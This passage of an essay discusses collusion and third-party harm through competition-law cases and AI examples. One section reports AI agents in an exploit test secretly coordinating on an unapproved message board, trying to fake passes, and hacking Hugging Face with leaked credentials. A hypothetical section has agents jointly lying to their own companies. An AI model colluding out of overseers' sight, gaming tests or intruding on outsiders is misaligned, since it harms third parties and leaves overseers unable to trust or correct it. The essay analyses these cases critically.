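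The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) tried to measure the benefit in euros. It asked more than 1,600 consumers to choose between hypothetical packs of chicken. Someone who picks a better-treated bird at 10 euros a kilo over an ordinary one at 8 is willing to pay at least 2 euros a kilo more for better treatment. From many such choices, ACM estimated that consumers would pay an extra 82 cents a kilo for the new standard, mostly for the sake of the chickens. It put the extra cost at 1.46 euros a kilo and assumed shoppers would pay all of it. They would therefore be 64 cents a kilo worse off, so the plan failed the fair-share condition.

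ACM also doubted that the supermarkets needed an agreement, because they already sold some better-treated chicken. In ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, chairman Chris Fonteijn said that better information could persuade more people to buy it. Van der Veer finds this unconvincing because, although organic chicken appeals to shoppers who don't mind paying more, supermarkets compete fiercely over the cheapest chicken, and one that stopped selling it might lose customers to the others.

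The 82 cents measures what the benefit is worth to people who buy chicken. It leaves out vegetarians, some of whom may care more about chickens than any shopper does, and people who breathe the ammonia from a nearby farm but don't buy chicken. The chickens had the most to gain, but their welfare counted only as far as shoppers would pay for it. If the benefits to everyone who didn't buy chicken came to more than 64 cents a kilo, the plan was worth its cost, but the fair-share condition gave ACM little reason to check whether they did.

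Van der Veer adds that shoppers value only what they know about. Dutch consumers had heard a lot about chicken farming, but an equally worthwhile plan to improve conditions in an obscure trade would have scored worse just because few people knew of the problem.

A survey after the decision seemed to contradict ACM. According to NL Times' *Survey* (2015), 65% of Dutch people supported the agreement and only 15% wanted to keep battery-farmed chicken. An environmental group had commissioned the survey, and approving of more expensive chicken is easier than paying for it. But this survey and ACM's may both be right. A shopper could reasonably refuse to pay 1.46 euros extra on her own to improve one chicken's life, yet vote for an agreement that improves the lives of nearly all of them.

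Competition later achieved more than the agreement had aimed for. ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* reports that by 2020 virtually all the chicken in Dutch supermarkets came from birds kept in better conditions than the plan required. The supermarkets and their suppliers had started their own schemes after the refusal, and ACM's *Welfare of today’s chicken and that of the ‘Chicken of Tomorrow’* reports that the faster-growing breeds had practically disappeared from the shelves. This is good evidence that supermarkets could act separately, but the agreement might have worked sooner, and the row over it may have helped to change what the supermarkets sold.

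### How regulators count people who don't buy

The European Commission once took a more generous view of benefits to outsiders. In a decision published in 2000, it exempted an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing machine suppliers to stop making and importing the least efficient models. It expected buyers to recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. It also reasoned that the environmental benefits to society would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing.

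The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more cautious. Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission kept its traditional position while considering broader kinds of benefit. Companies can count what buyers would pay to help others, as ACM did with the chickens. They can also count the buyers' share of benefits to a wider group, but only if the buyers substantially overlap with that group. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. People in Europe who buy shirts made from sustainable cotton probably don't live near the cotton fields, so the benefit of cleaner water there probably doesn't count.

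The market with the smoky factories illustrates this rule. Suppose a filter would stop all the damage and add 10 to the cost of each unit. If only one firm fitted the filter, it would have to charge at least 30 and would lose every buyer to its rival, which could still charge 20. If both firms agree to fit filters but keep competing on price, they will charge 30 and sell 70 units.

| | Competition, no filters | Agreed filters, competition on price | Change |
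|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 2,450 | −750 |
| Damage to neighbours | 2,400 | 0 | −2,400 |
| Total surplus minus damage | 800 | 2,450 | +1,650 |

The agreement roughly triples the total, but the buyers lose 750. If they suffer a quarter of the damage themselves, they get back 600 and the agreement fails. If they suffer a third of it, they get back 800 and it can pass. So whether the firms may agree to fit the same filters at the same cost depends on how many of their customers live nearby.

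An agreement to charge 60 would fail even if the buyers and the neighbours were the same people, since they would lose 2,400 as buyers and gain only 1,200 as neighbours. The filters also show that the high price isn't needed to protect anyone.

Companies have found the guidance discouraging. A column in PYMNTS (2023) complained that it is unclear how far benefits to society count and that anyone who claims them faces a heavy burden of proof. The Commission's reluctance is understandable, though, because almost any cartel can find an outsider who benefits. For example, two tobacco companies that agreed to double their prices could truthfully say that they were saving people from lung disease. According to Linklaters' *Baby steps*, the Commission feared a flood of such claims and refused to go as far as the Dutch and British regulators wanted.

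Under ACM's draft guidelines of 2021, by contrast, buyers would not need full compensation if an agreement reduced environmental damage and helped the country meet a binding standard or policy goal. ACM reasoned that the buyers' own demand causes the damage. This argument is strong in the filter example, because the buyers' surplus of 3,200 depends on dumping 2,400 of damage on the neighbours, so they can hardly object to paying 10 more to stop it. The argument doesn't help firms that want to charge 60, because only 10 of the increase would pay for cleanup. ACM has since followed the Commission's guidelines, though it said in 2023 that it would generally not investigate some environmental agreements further.

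Britain's Competition and Markets Authority made an exception for climate change. Its *Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) counts the benefits of climate agreements to all consumers in the United Kingdom, whether or not they buy the product, and many of those benefits will arrive decades later. For other environmental agreements, it counts only benefits to the product's own consumers. Even for climate agreements, it leaves out benefits to people abroad, although carbon dioxide from a British factory also harms people in Bangladesh. Neither the Dutch proposal nor the British exception would have helped the chickens much, since both cover the environment, not animal welfare.

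### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents imposed direct losses on several outsiders to their task. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses, and it intended them to work in isolation from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 1,200 agents reached a message board that OpenAI had not approved and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

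Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents wanted to fake a pass, and they hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked. They expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without involving Hugging Face.

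| Who | What the agents did to them | What they had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spoiled its test and broke into some of its research systems | A hacking test in a closed environment |
| Hugging Face | Ran their own code on its servers and copied private code | Hosting and processing files for its users |
| Owners of five datasets | Accessed their files | Storing data with Hugging Face |
| People whose login details had leaked | Used their accounts | Nothing, though some may have been careless |
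| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | Took over its application as a base for the attack | Letting outsiders use the application |
| An account holder at a company OpenAI doesn't name | Stored stolen login details and attack files in the account | Nothing |

The data losses were fairly small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later account that the five datasets all appeared to relate to the test and its companion, CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were technical details of search queries. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock, rebuilding compromised machines and reporting the attack to the police. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which meant that many people the attack had not directly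 affected had to spend time on precautions.

Modal says the agents did not compromise its own infrastructure. They got in through an entry point that its customer had left unsecured, according to Fortune (2026). Leaving it unsecured did not give the agents permission to use it, though the customer may have been careless.

More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help the others. The investigators are more certain of the numbers than of the reasons because they relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and some of those agents were built on one of the two models that had taken part.

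If they are right about the reasons, the agents weren't simply selfish. Some even ruined their own chances of passing to get information for the rest, and this loyalty made things worse for everyone outside the group. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* contrasts "self-interested" collusive actions with "socially beneficial" ones, but an agent that sacrifices itself for a group of cheats fits neither description.

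### If OpenAI had approved

If OpenAI had approved of the message board, the agents' conversations there would have been ordinary teamwork. OpenAI says communication between agents is "not inherently problematic", and it trains its models to work together through a tool it provides. A test in which agents share notes measures what the team can do rather than what one agent can do. OpenAI may run such a test, provided it doesn't mislead anyone who relies on the result.

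If OpenAI had also approved of the attack and told the agents to search Hugging Face's servers for clues, the agents would not have been colluding under a definition that protects only the designer, because they would have been pursuing the designer's objective. But Hugging Face, the owners of the datasets and Modal's customer would have suffered the same losses, and they would have had more to complain about because OpenAI would have harmed them on purpose. The definition gives the right answer about the real attack only because OpenAI did not want it.

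A defender of the definition could say that we don't need the word "collusion" for the approved attack. If a company orders its agents to break into a server, it has committed a break-in, however many agents it used. American antitrust law treats firms similarly. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, because the two are one business.

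This is partly right. A single agent that broke into Hugging Face would have wronged it too, so Hugging Face's main complaint is about the intrusion. But the coordination also mattered, because Wijk and colleagues think that equally capable agents working alone probably couldn't have reached some of the same goals. Keeping the agents apart therefore helped protect outsiders who didn't know about the test. OpenAI may have good reasons to let agents work together, but it then has to protect those outsiders in some other way. The definition of collusion also affects which attacks are detected, since a monitor that checks only for departures from the designer's wishes wouldn't flag an attack the designer had approved.

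Hugging Face could have permitted an attack on its own systems. Companies often hire people to test their defences by breaking in, and if Hugging Face had hired OpenAI to do this, the agents would have been providing a service. But it couldn't have consented on behalf of Modal's customer or the people whose login details had leaked. If a definition lets the operators involved decide which actions are harmful, and only OpenAI and Hugging Face are consulted, the same third parties are left out.

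Computer crime law also depends on the permission of the computer's owner, not the attacker's. Schneier, a security expert, asks why the US government isn't prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that disabled thousands of computers after a graduate student released it as an experiment. An appeals court upheld the student's conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he hadn't intended the damage. OpenAI says its agents' actions were unintended, which is an important difference from the student's case, but that difference would disappear if OpenAI had approved the attack.

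Modal's customer had no reason to know that OpenAI's test existed, so it couldn't have protected itself by reading OpenAI's plans. It also can't rely entirely on developers to contain their agents. Cotra told Axios that concentrating only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will get better at finding holes. She wants AI companies, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards and enforce them uniformly. People who neither build nor use the agents would depend on others to negotiate those standards for them.

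## Future people, and agreements to slow AI development

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google publicly backed a common effort to slow AI development. Within a week, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought a class action against the companies in California. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

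The lawsuit is about coordination between companies, but AI agents could face a similar choice if their customers wanted a result that would endanger other people. In both cases, some of the people at risk may not have been born yet, so they can't buy a subscription or go to court.

### An agreement made in public

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors, which he says has made progress much faster since about the summer. The second is his fear, after the attack on Hugging Face, that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

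Under Amodei's plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

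Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably to Amodei's essay the same day. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said a few days later that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

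The plaintiffs want treble damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They also don't allege that the companies invented the danger.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove their allegations. The plaintiffs may have trouble showing that there was an agreement. If one baker says publicly that bread ought to cost more and another says he agrees, they have shared an opinion but haven't necessarily agreed to raise prices. Lehane's remark is better evidence of joint work, though that work may have been more about testing than the pace of development. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring AI progress but not on the limit, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down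 AI?* (2026). If so, they are unlikely to have settled on a limit in September, although a looser promise to go slower could also be an agreement.

The alleged harm is to quality, not price. Subscribers would still get models that improve, but more slowly than under full competition. The European Commission punished German carmakers for a comparable agreement not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. But that agreement left other people breathing dirtier air, whereas the AI companies say slowing down would protect other people.

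Subscribers might benefit from a slowdown too. If it prevented an attack that would have shut down the internet, they would be better off with a model that improved more slowly but that they could still access. The plaintiffs compare the slowdown with faster progress and no disaster, and nobody knows whether subscribers would have got that.

The companies may also have selfish reasons to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gains from any agreement that makes it harder to overtake, and all the companies save money if none has to rush. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but outsiders have good reason not to rely on his word alone.

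### The request for an exemption

Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need the government's help to be legal. He wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs cite the request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. This seems a little unfair to Amodei, since a company that asks for permission in public is behaving better than one that says nothing, although asking for a waiver did not give the companies one.

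American officials were mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, as Godoy reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). He worried that new rules would keep out challengers while the exemption let established companies cooperate. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley ruled out supporting an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that companies sought as broad. A moat is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors.

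A top US official was more open to the idea, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

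European officials differed in emphasis. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, supported slower development, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), while the EU's antitrust chief said competition in AI reduces risk. Competition could do this if customers prefer safe models or companies expose one another's failures. It is less likely to help when most of the damage falls on people who aren't customers.

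European companies also have nobody to ask for a waiver, as Constantin notes. Until 2004 they could ask the Commission to exempt an agreement under Article 101(3). Since then they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, with at most informal guidance.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says American companies have more options than the debate over a waiver suggests. For instance, they can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would sue. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many of them wanted this kind of guidance. But a favourable answer doesn't prevent customers from suing, so it might not have stopped the subscribers' case. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call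 the exemption request "a ruse", though they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

By November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for a law, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree with each other on a speed limit. It would also bind companies that would never have joined an agreement.

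### Agents that hold back a dangerous discovery

Suppose two chemical companies each have an AI agent look for a cheaper pesticide. Both agents find the same compound and realise that a simple change would turn it into a poison that could kill thousands of people. If only one agent holds the compound back, the other company will sell it and the recipe will soon be public. The agents therefore exchange messages and agree to report finding nothing.

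The agents have coordinated against their own customers to protect people who will never hear about it. The customers can hardly claim a right to a product that puts so many others at risk, but they were owed an honest report and the agents lied to them. The lie also stops anyone from checking the agents' judgement. A chemist might have known that the poison breaks down within minutes, or found a safer version of the pesticide.

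Each agent could instead tell its own company what it had found and openly decline to hand over the recipe, without consulting the other agent. The companies could then go to a regulator with the power to stop both from making the compound. Being open might protect the public less well than the lie, because a company could hire a less scrupulous agent. However, agents that can arrange a lie together can do so for bad reasons as well as good ones, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to help one another.

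Outsiders may also struggle to tell a public-spirited agreement from a selfish one. If the new pesticide would ruin sales of both companies' older products, the companies' managers might be glad to have the agents call it dangerous. Human sellers have often claimed that competition would be unsafe.

### The engineers who would not compete on price

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to bid competitively. Engineers could discuss fees only after a client had chosen them for the job. When the US government sued, the society replied that price competition would endanger the public, because engineers who had bid too low would be tempted to skimp on their designs, and buildings and bridges might fail.

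In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether low bids were dangerous. It held that Congress had chosen competition, so courts could not ask whether competition was good for a particular trade. Badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people, and the Court thought that exempting dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. An industry that finds competition too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption.

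Congress had accepted much of the engineers' reasoning for the government's own purchases. Under the Brooks Act of 1972, federal agencies choose engineers by their qualifications and then negotiate the price. So the society's policy wasn't absurd, but the society had no authority to impose it on every other client in the country.

Lawyers cite the case now because the AI companies' argument resembles the engineers'. One expert quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that the ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The expert also thought that competition agencies lack the expertise to do this, and that if safety were considered, other political aims would soon be considered too.

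Some agreements between AI companies would resemble the engineers' ban more than others. The ban covered simple projects as well as complicated ones, and clients who were able to judge a low bid. AI companies that agreed only on how to test models for dangerous abilities could say they were still competing on everything else. An agreement on how fast to improve models would be much more like the ban, because customers choose between models largely by quality.

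Another of the Chamber's experts suggested leaving AI safety to a standard-setting organisation. Such organisations can be useful, but companies can capture them. In 1980 a fire-safety association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, but they were also protecting their sales. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them.

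### Five Dutch coal plants

Unlike the American court, the Dutch competition authority, ACM, was willing to weigh public benefits against higher prices. In 2013 Dutch power companies planned to close five coal-fired plants from the 1980s as part of a national energy agreement with the government, unions and environmental groups. The plants made up about a tenth of the country's generating capacity, so closing them would make electricity more expensive.

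ACM estimated that the closures would cost electricity users about 75 million euros a year. It valued the resulting cuts in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine dust at about 30 million. In ACM's view, the costs of the companies' plan therefore exceeded its benefits by 45 million euros a year.

ACM counted no benefit from lower carbon dioxide emissions. The EU caps the total emissions of power stations and large factories and lets companies trade permits within the cap. If the Dutch plants closed, their owners could sell the permits they no longer needed, and someone else would emit the same amount. An agreement that appeared to help future generations might therefore have done nothing for the climate.

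The result could have been different if the companies had also cancelled the permits. If this had permanently kept 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year out of the atmosphere, a benefit of only 4.50 euros a tonne would have made up the missing 45 million. Most estimates of the damage from a tonne are much higher. But much of that damage would fall on people in other countries or later in the century, so the agreement would have passed only if ACM had counted those people.

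The Dutch government later closed the plants by setting efficiency standards for power stations, and the last of the five shut in 2017. Electricity users still had to pay for the closures, but a government they could vote out had made the decision.

### Damage fifty years away

Counting future people also means deciding how much weight to give them. In the market with two pricing agents, coordination comes out ahead, 1,200 to 800, if each unit sold does 30 of damage to people who live nearby. Suppose the damage instead happens in 50 years. Economists usually discount future costs, giving them less weight the later they occur. At 3% a year, damage of 30 in 50 years counts as 30 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰, or about 6.84, today.

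| Discount rate | Weight today of 30 of damage | Total if agents compete | Total if agents coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.00 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 1.4% | 14.97 | 2,002 | 1,801 |
| 3% | 6.84 | 2,653 | 2,126 |

The physical damage is the same in every row, but competition wins at any rate above about 0.8%. At 3%, it wins by 2,653 to 2,126.

One reason to discount is that money can grow. If the firms set aside 6.84 for each unit and earn 3% a year on it, they will have 30 per unit to compensate the victims in 50 years. Competing firms would then charge 26.84 and sell about 73 units, and the total would be about 2,676, slightly more than under competition without the fund. But someone has to set the money aside and keep it from being spent for 50 years. Otherwise the victims will suffer the damage and receive no compensation.

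People in 50 years will probably also be richer, so losing a given amount of money should matter less to them. This is a fair reason to discount the cost of a broken window, but a much weaker reason to discount damage to somebody's lungs.

Some people discount the future just because it comes later. Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Economists often use a formula named after him to separate it from the effect of growing wealth:

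r = δ + ηg

The discount rate is r = δ + ηg, where δ is the part that depends on time alone, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. In the *Stern Review* (2006), a report on climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at only 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. With η at 1 and g at 1.3%, the discount rate is 1.4%.

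Many economists thought Stern's discount rate was too low, but even at that rate competition scores higher than the cartel, 2,002 to 1,801. Someone defending the cartel would also have to reject nearly half of the discount for growing wealth, which is easier to justify if the damage is to health.

Discounting makes little difference to the AI companies' dispute, because Amodei expects serious danger within about a year. At an annual discount rate of 3%, a loss one year away counts 97% as much as the same loss today.

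### People who would not otherwise exist

Future people's claims raise another problem, even for someone who never discounts them. Suppose two makers of building insulation learn that their products will give off a poisonous gas after eighty years. They agree to keep quiet and go on selling the insulation. Today's buyers will be dead by then, so the victims will be people like Ana, who is born in one of the insulated houses and develops a lung disease.

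Derek Parfit described the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Ana grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if her parents had conceived at another time, they would have had a different child. If the firms had told the truth, builders would have used other materials and put up different houses, so people would have lived in different places and met different partners. After eighty years, Ana would almost certainly not have existed. If her life is worth living despite the disease, the firms' silence hasn't made her worse off. So if people can wrong only those they make worse off, the firms haven't wronged Ana.

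Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion can't handle this case either, because it requires comparing each victim's payoff under two joint policies, and Ana exists under only one of them.

Few people would say that the firms did nothing wrong. Parfit's answer was a principle that doesn't depend on who the victims are. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse when those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. Under this principle the firms' silence is wrong, but Ana has no complaint of her own, so the wrong is not done to her.

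Other philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman, deny that harming someone means making her worse off than she would have been. On their view, causing someone pain or disease harms her even if she would not otherwise have existed. One objection is that parents also help cause their children's illnesses simply by having children. But most parents do what they can to keep their children well, while the insulation makers hid a danger to protect their profits.

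James Woodward argues in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) that an act can violate people's rights without making them worse off. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saves his life but still wrongs him. Similarly, Ana may have a right not to have anyone knowingly poison her home. Parfit suggested that people like Ana might waive such a right because they are glad to be alive. But the firms never asked her, and she can be glad to be alive without consenting to what they did.

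Woodward's answer suits collusion best, because colluders can wrong someone who loses nothing by it. Two builders who discuss their sealed bids wrong the council even if it doesn't pay more as a result. Similarly, firms with a duty to report dangers could wrong the people those reports are meant to protect, including people who don't exist yet. In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), David Boonin instead accepts that such conduct wrongs nobody. His view is consistent, but it would let colluders avoid wronging anybody by delaying the damage long enough.

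The non-identity problem applies to fewer people than it may seem to. Damage that arrives in fifty years will still affect people alive today, such as a five-year-old who will then be 55. Nearly everyone whom AI might harm in the next few years is also alive now.

If AI killed everybody, no future people would exist to be wronged. Many philosophers still think the loss of all future generations would be a very great loss, but the case for slowing AI development doesn't depend on that view.

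About 60 million people die each year. Suppose faster AI progress would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of everybody dying by more than 0.075 percentage points. Nobody knows the true numbers, and the sick people who would die waiting have an obvious interest in whether AI is delayed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

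### Who can speak for the unborn

Colluders can easily claim to be acting for future people, who can't contradict them. Oil companies that restrict output to raise prices could say they are saving fuel for future generations. AI companies could say that slowing development would keep future people safe, or that speeding it up would cure their diseases. ACM, the Dutch competition authority, could ask shoppers how much they valued better treatment of chickens, but it can't survey people who haven't been born yet.

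Future people can't testify, but neither can babies, and courts appoint someone to represent babies. The usual answer to the problem of proving what future people need is that a public body should judge it, not the colluders. Some courts have let living people speak for future generations, as the Supreme Court of the Philippines did in *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), when it allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences. Germany's Constitutional Court was more cautious in 2021. It found part of a climate law unconstitutional because the law left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030, but the court relied on the rights of young people who were already alive. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do but can't overrule them.

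A body that judges agreements between AI companies would need more power than an outside evaluator has. Amodei compares his proposed evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An outside evaluator can report that a company has broken its promises, but can't fine it.

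The United States already has a way to supervise some agreements between competitors. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can approve voluntary agreements needed for national defence or emergencies, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Federal officials have to run the meetings, and approvals expire unless the government renews them. A slowdown agreement on these terms would be easier to defend than one the companies had approved themselves.

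Public bodies can also judge badly. Elected officials depend on the votes of people alive today, and an administration that wants to stay ahead of China may give too little weight to the dangers of going fast. If the government refuses to act, each company can still slow down on its own and publish its reasons, and the subscribers who sued say they would accept that. But it may then lose customers to companies that don't. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a signed statement, and asked the government to support a global effort.

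## Who has a claim, and what to do when claims conflict

Renters, overseers, attacked companies and people not yet born have each needed a separate argument for why their losses count. A general test of who has standing would replace some of these arguments and might identify people nobody has considered. Business ethics and democratic theory both offer such tests.

### Stakeholders

In *Strategic Management* (1984), the business scholar R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, an organisation's pursuit of its objectives. He was advising managers, who tended to think mainly about shareholders and needed to know who else might disrupt their plans.

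Critics usually complain that this definition excludes nobody. Under it, the third baker is a stakeholder in her rivals' partnership, but a burglar is also a stakeholder in the shop he plans to rob, so calling someone a stakeholder can't show that coordination wronged them. The definition is still useful as a checklist, because a landlord who used it before adopting pricing software would at least have had to list the people who couldn't afford to move in.

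Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood tried to narrow the list in 1997 by sorting stakeholders according to their power over the firm and the legitimacy and urgency of their claims. They predicted that managers would attend most to people with all three. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, people on the Alaskan coast had legitimate and urgent claims but little power over Exxon, so they depended on the state government and the courts.

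This theory describes whom managers notice, and it would be a mistake to use it to decide whom they wrong. A gang that locks a hospital's files and demands a ransom has power and urgency, but the hospital owes it nothing. Victims with the same complaint can also differ in power. Hugging Face could publicise the attack on its servers and give the police a full account, but someone whose leaked login details the agents used may not have known what happened.

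Phillips (2003), in *Stakeholder Legitimacy*, distinguishes the people a firm has a moral obligation to from those who merely have the power to help or harm the firm. He calls the first group's legitimacy normative and the second's derivative, because the firm has to deal with the second group for the sake of the first. For example, a hospital should take seriously a gang that could harm it, because the hospital owes its patients treatment.

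Phillips uses fairness to determine who has a normative claim. His principle, set out in *Stakeholder Theory, Organizational Ethics and a Principle of Stakeholder Fairness*, applies to cooperative schemes that benefit everyone in them and require some sacrifice. People who voluntarily accept the benefits take on obligations to the other participants, in proportion to what they accept. A landlord who takes rent therefore has obligations to tenants.

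But two firms that keep their prices at 60 are also in a mutually beneficial scheme, in which each gives up the chance to undercut the other. Taken alone, the principle implies that each owes it to the other to keep the cartel going. John Rawls, whose idea of fair play Phillips builds on, avoided this result by applying the idea only to just schemes. But we can't tell whether a scheme is just without knowing what its members owe to outsiders, and a principle about what participants owe each other doesn't cover that. The principle also doesn't help Hugging Face, which took no part in OpenAI's test and has to rely on the ordinary duty not to break into other people's computers.

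### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

Democratic theorists start instead by asking who should have a say in a decision. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's Codex: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. But he worried that it might entitle Latin Americans to vote in US elections, as a friend from the region had half-seriously proposed.

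The philosopher Robert Goodin broadened the principle further in 2007. Suppose a town has to send lorries past either Carl's house or Dora's. If only people the decision actually affects may vote, then whether Carl or Dora has a vote depends on which route is chosen, so nobody knows who can vote until the vote is over. Goodin concludes that anyone a possible decision might affect should have a vote.

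Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, points out that almost anyone might gain or lose from almost any decision, because a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else. Goodin accepts the implication and would, in principle, "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

Goodin also thinks that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. But they wouldn't cancel out exactly. If a million people voted at random on a decision that mattered to a thousand others, the million would usually favour one side by several hundred votes, and the thousand would lose about one time in six even if they all agreed. Lagerspetz makes the more serious objection that people with nothing at stake often vote from prejudice, or because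 they dislike how their neighbours live.

A narrower version seems more usable. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions a state has the authority and capacity to take. A similar limit makes sense for firms. The owner of a pricing agent can foresee that customers may pay more, but not that one of them will then cancel a holiday and a hotel will lose a booking.

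The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a law binds. Lagerspetz quotes Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. This principle explains why citizens may vote on laws that will make no practical difference to them. It fits private coordination awkwardly, because a price of 60 doesn't bind anyone to pay it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't give the company any orders.

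| Test | Renter | Human overseer | Attacked website | Person born in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman: can affect or be affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
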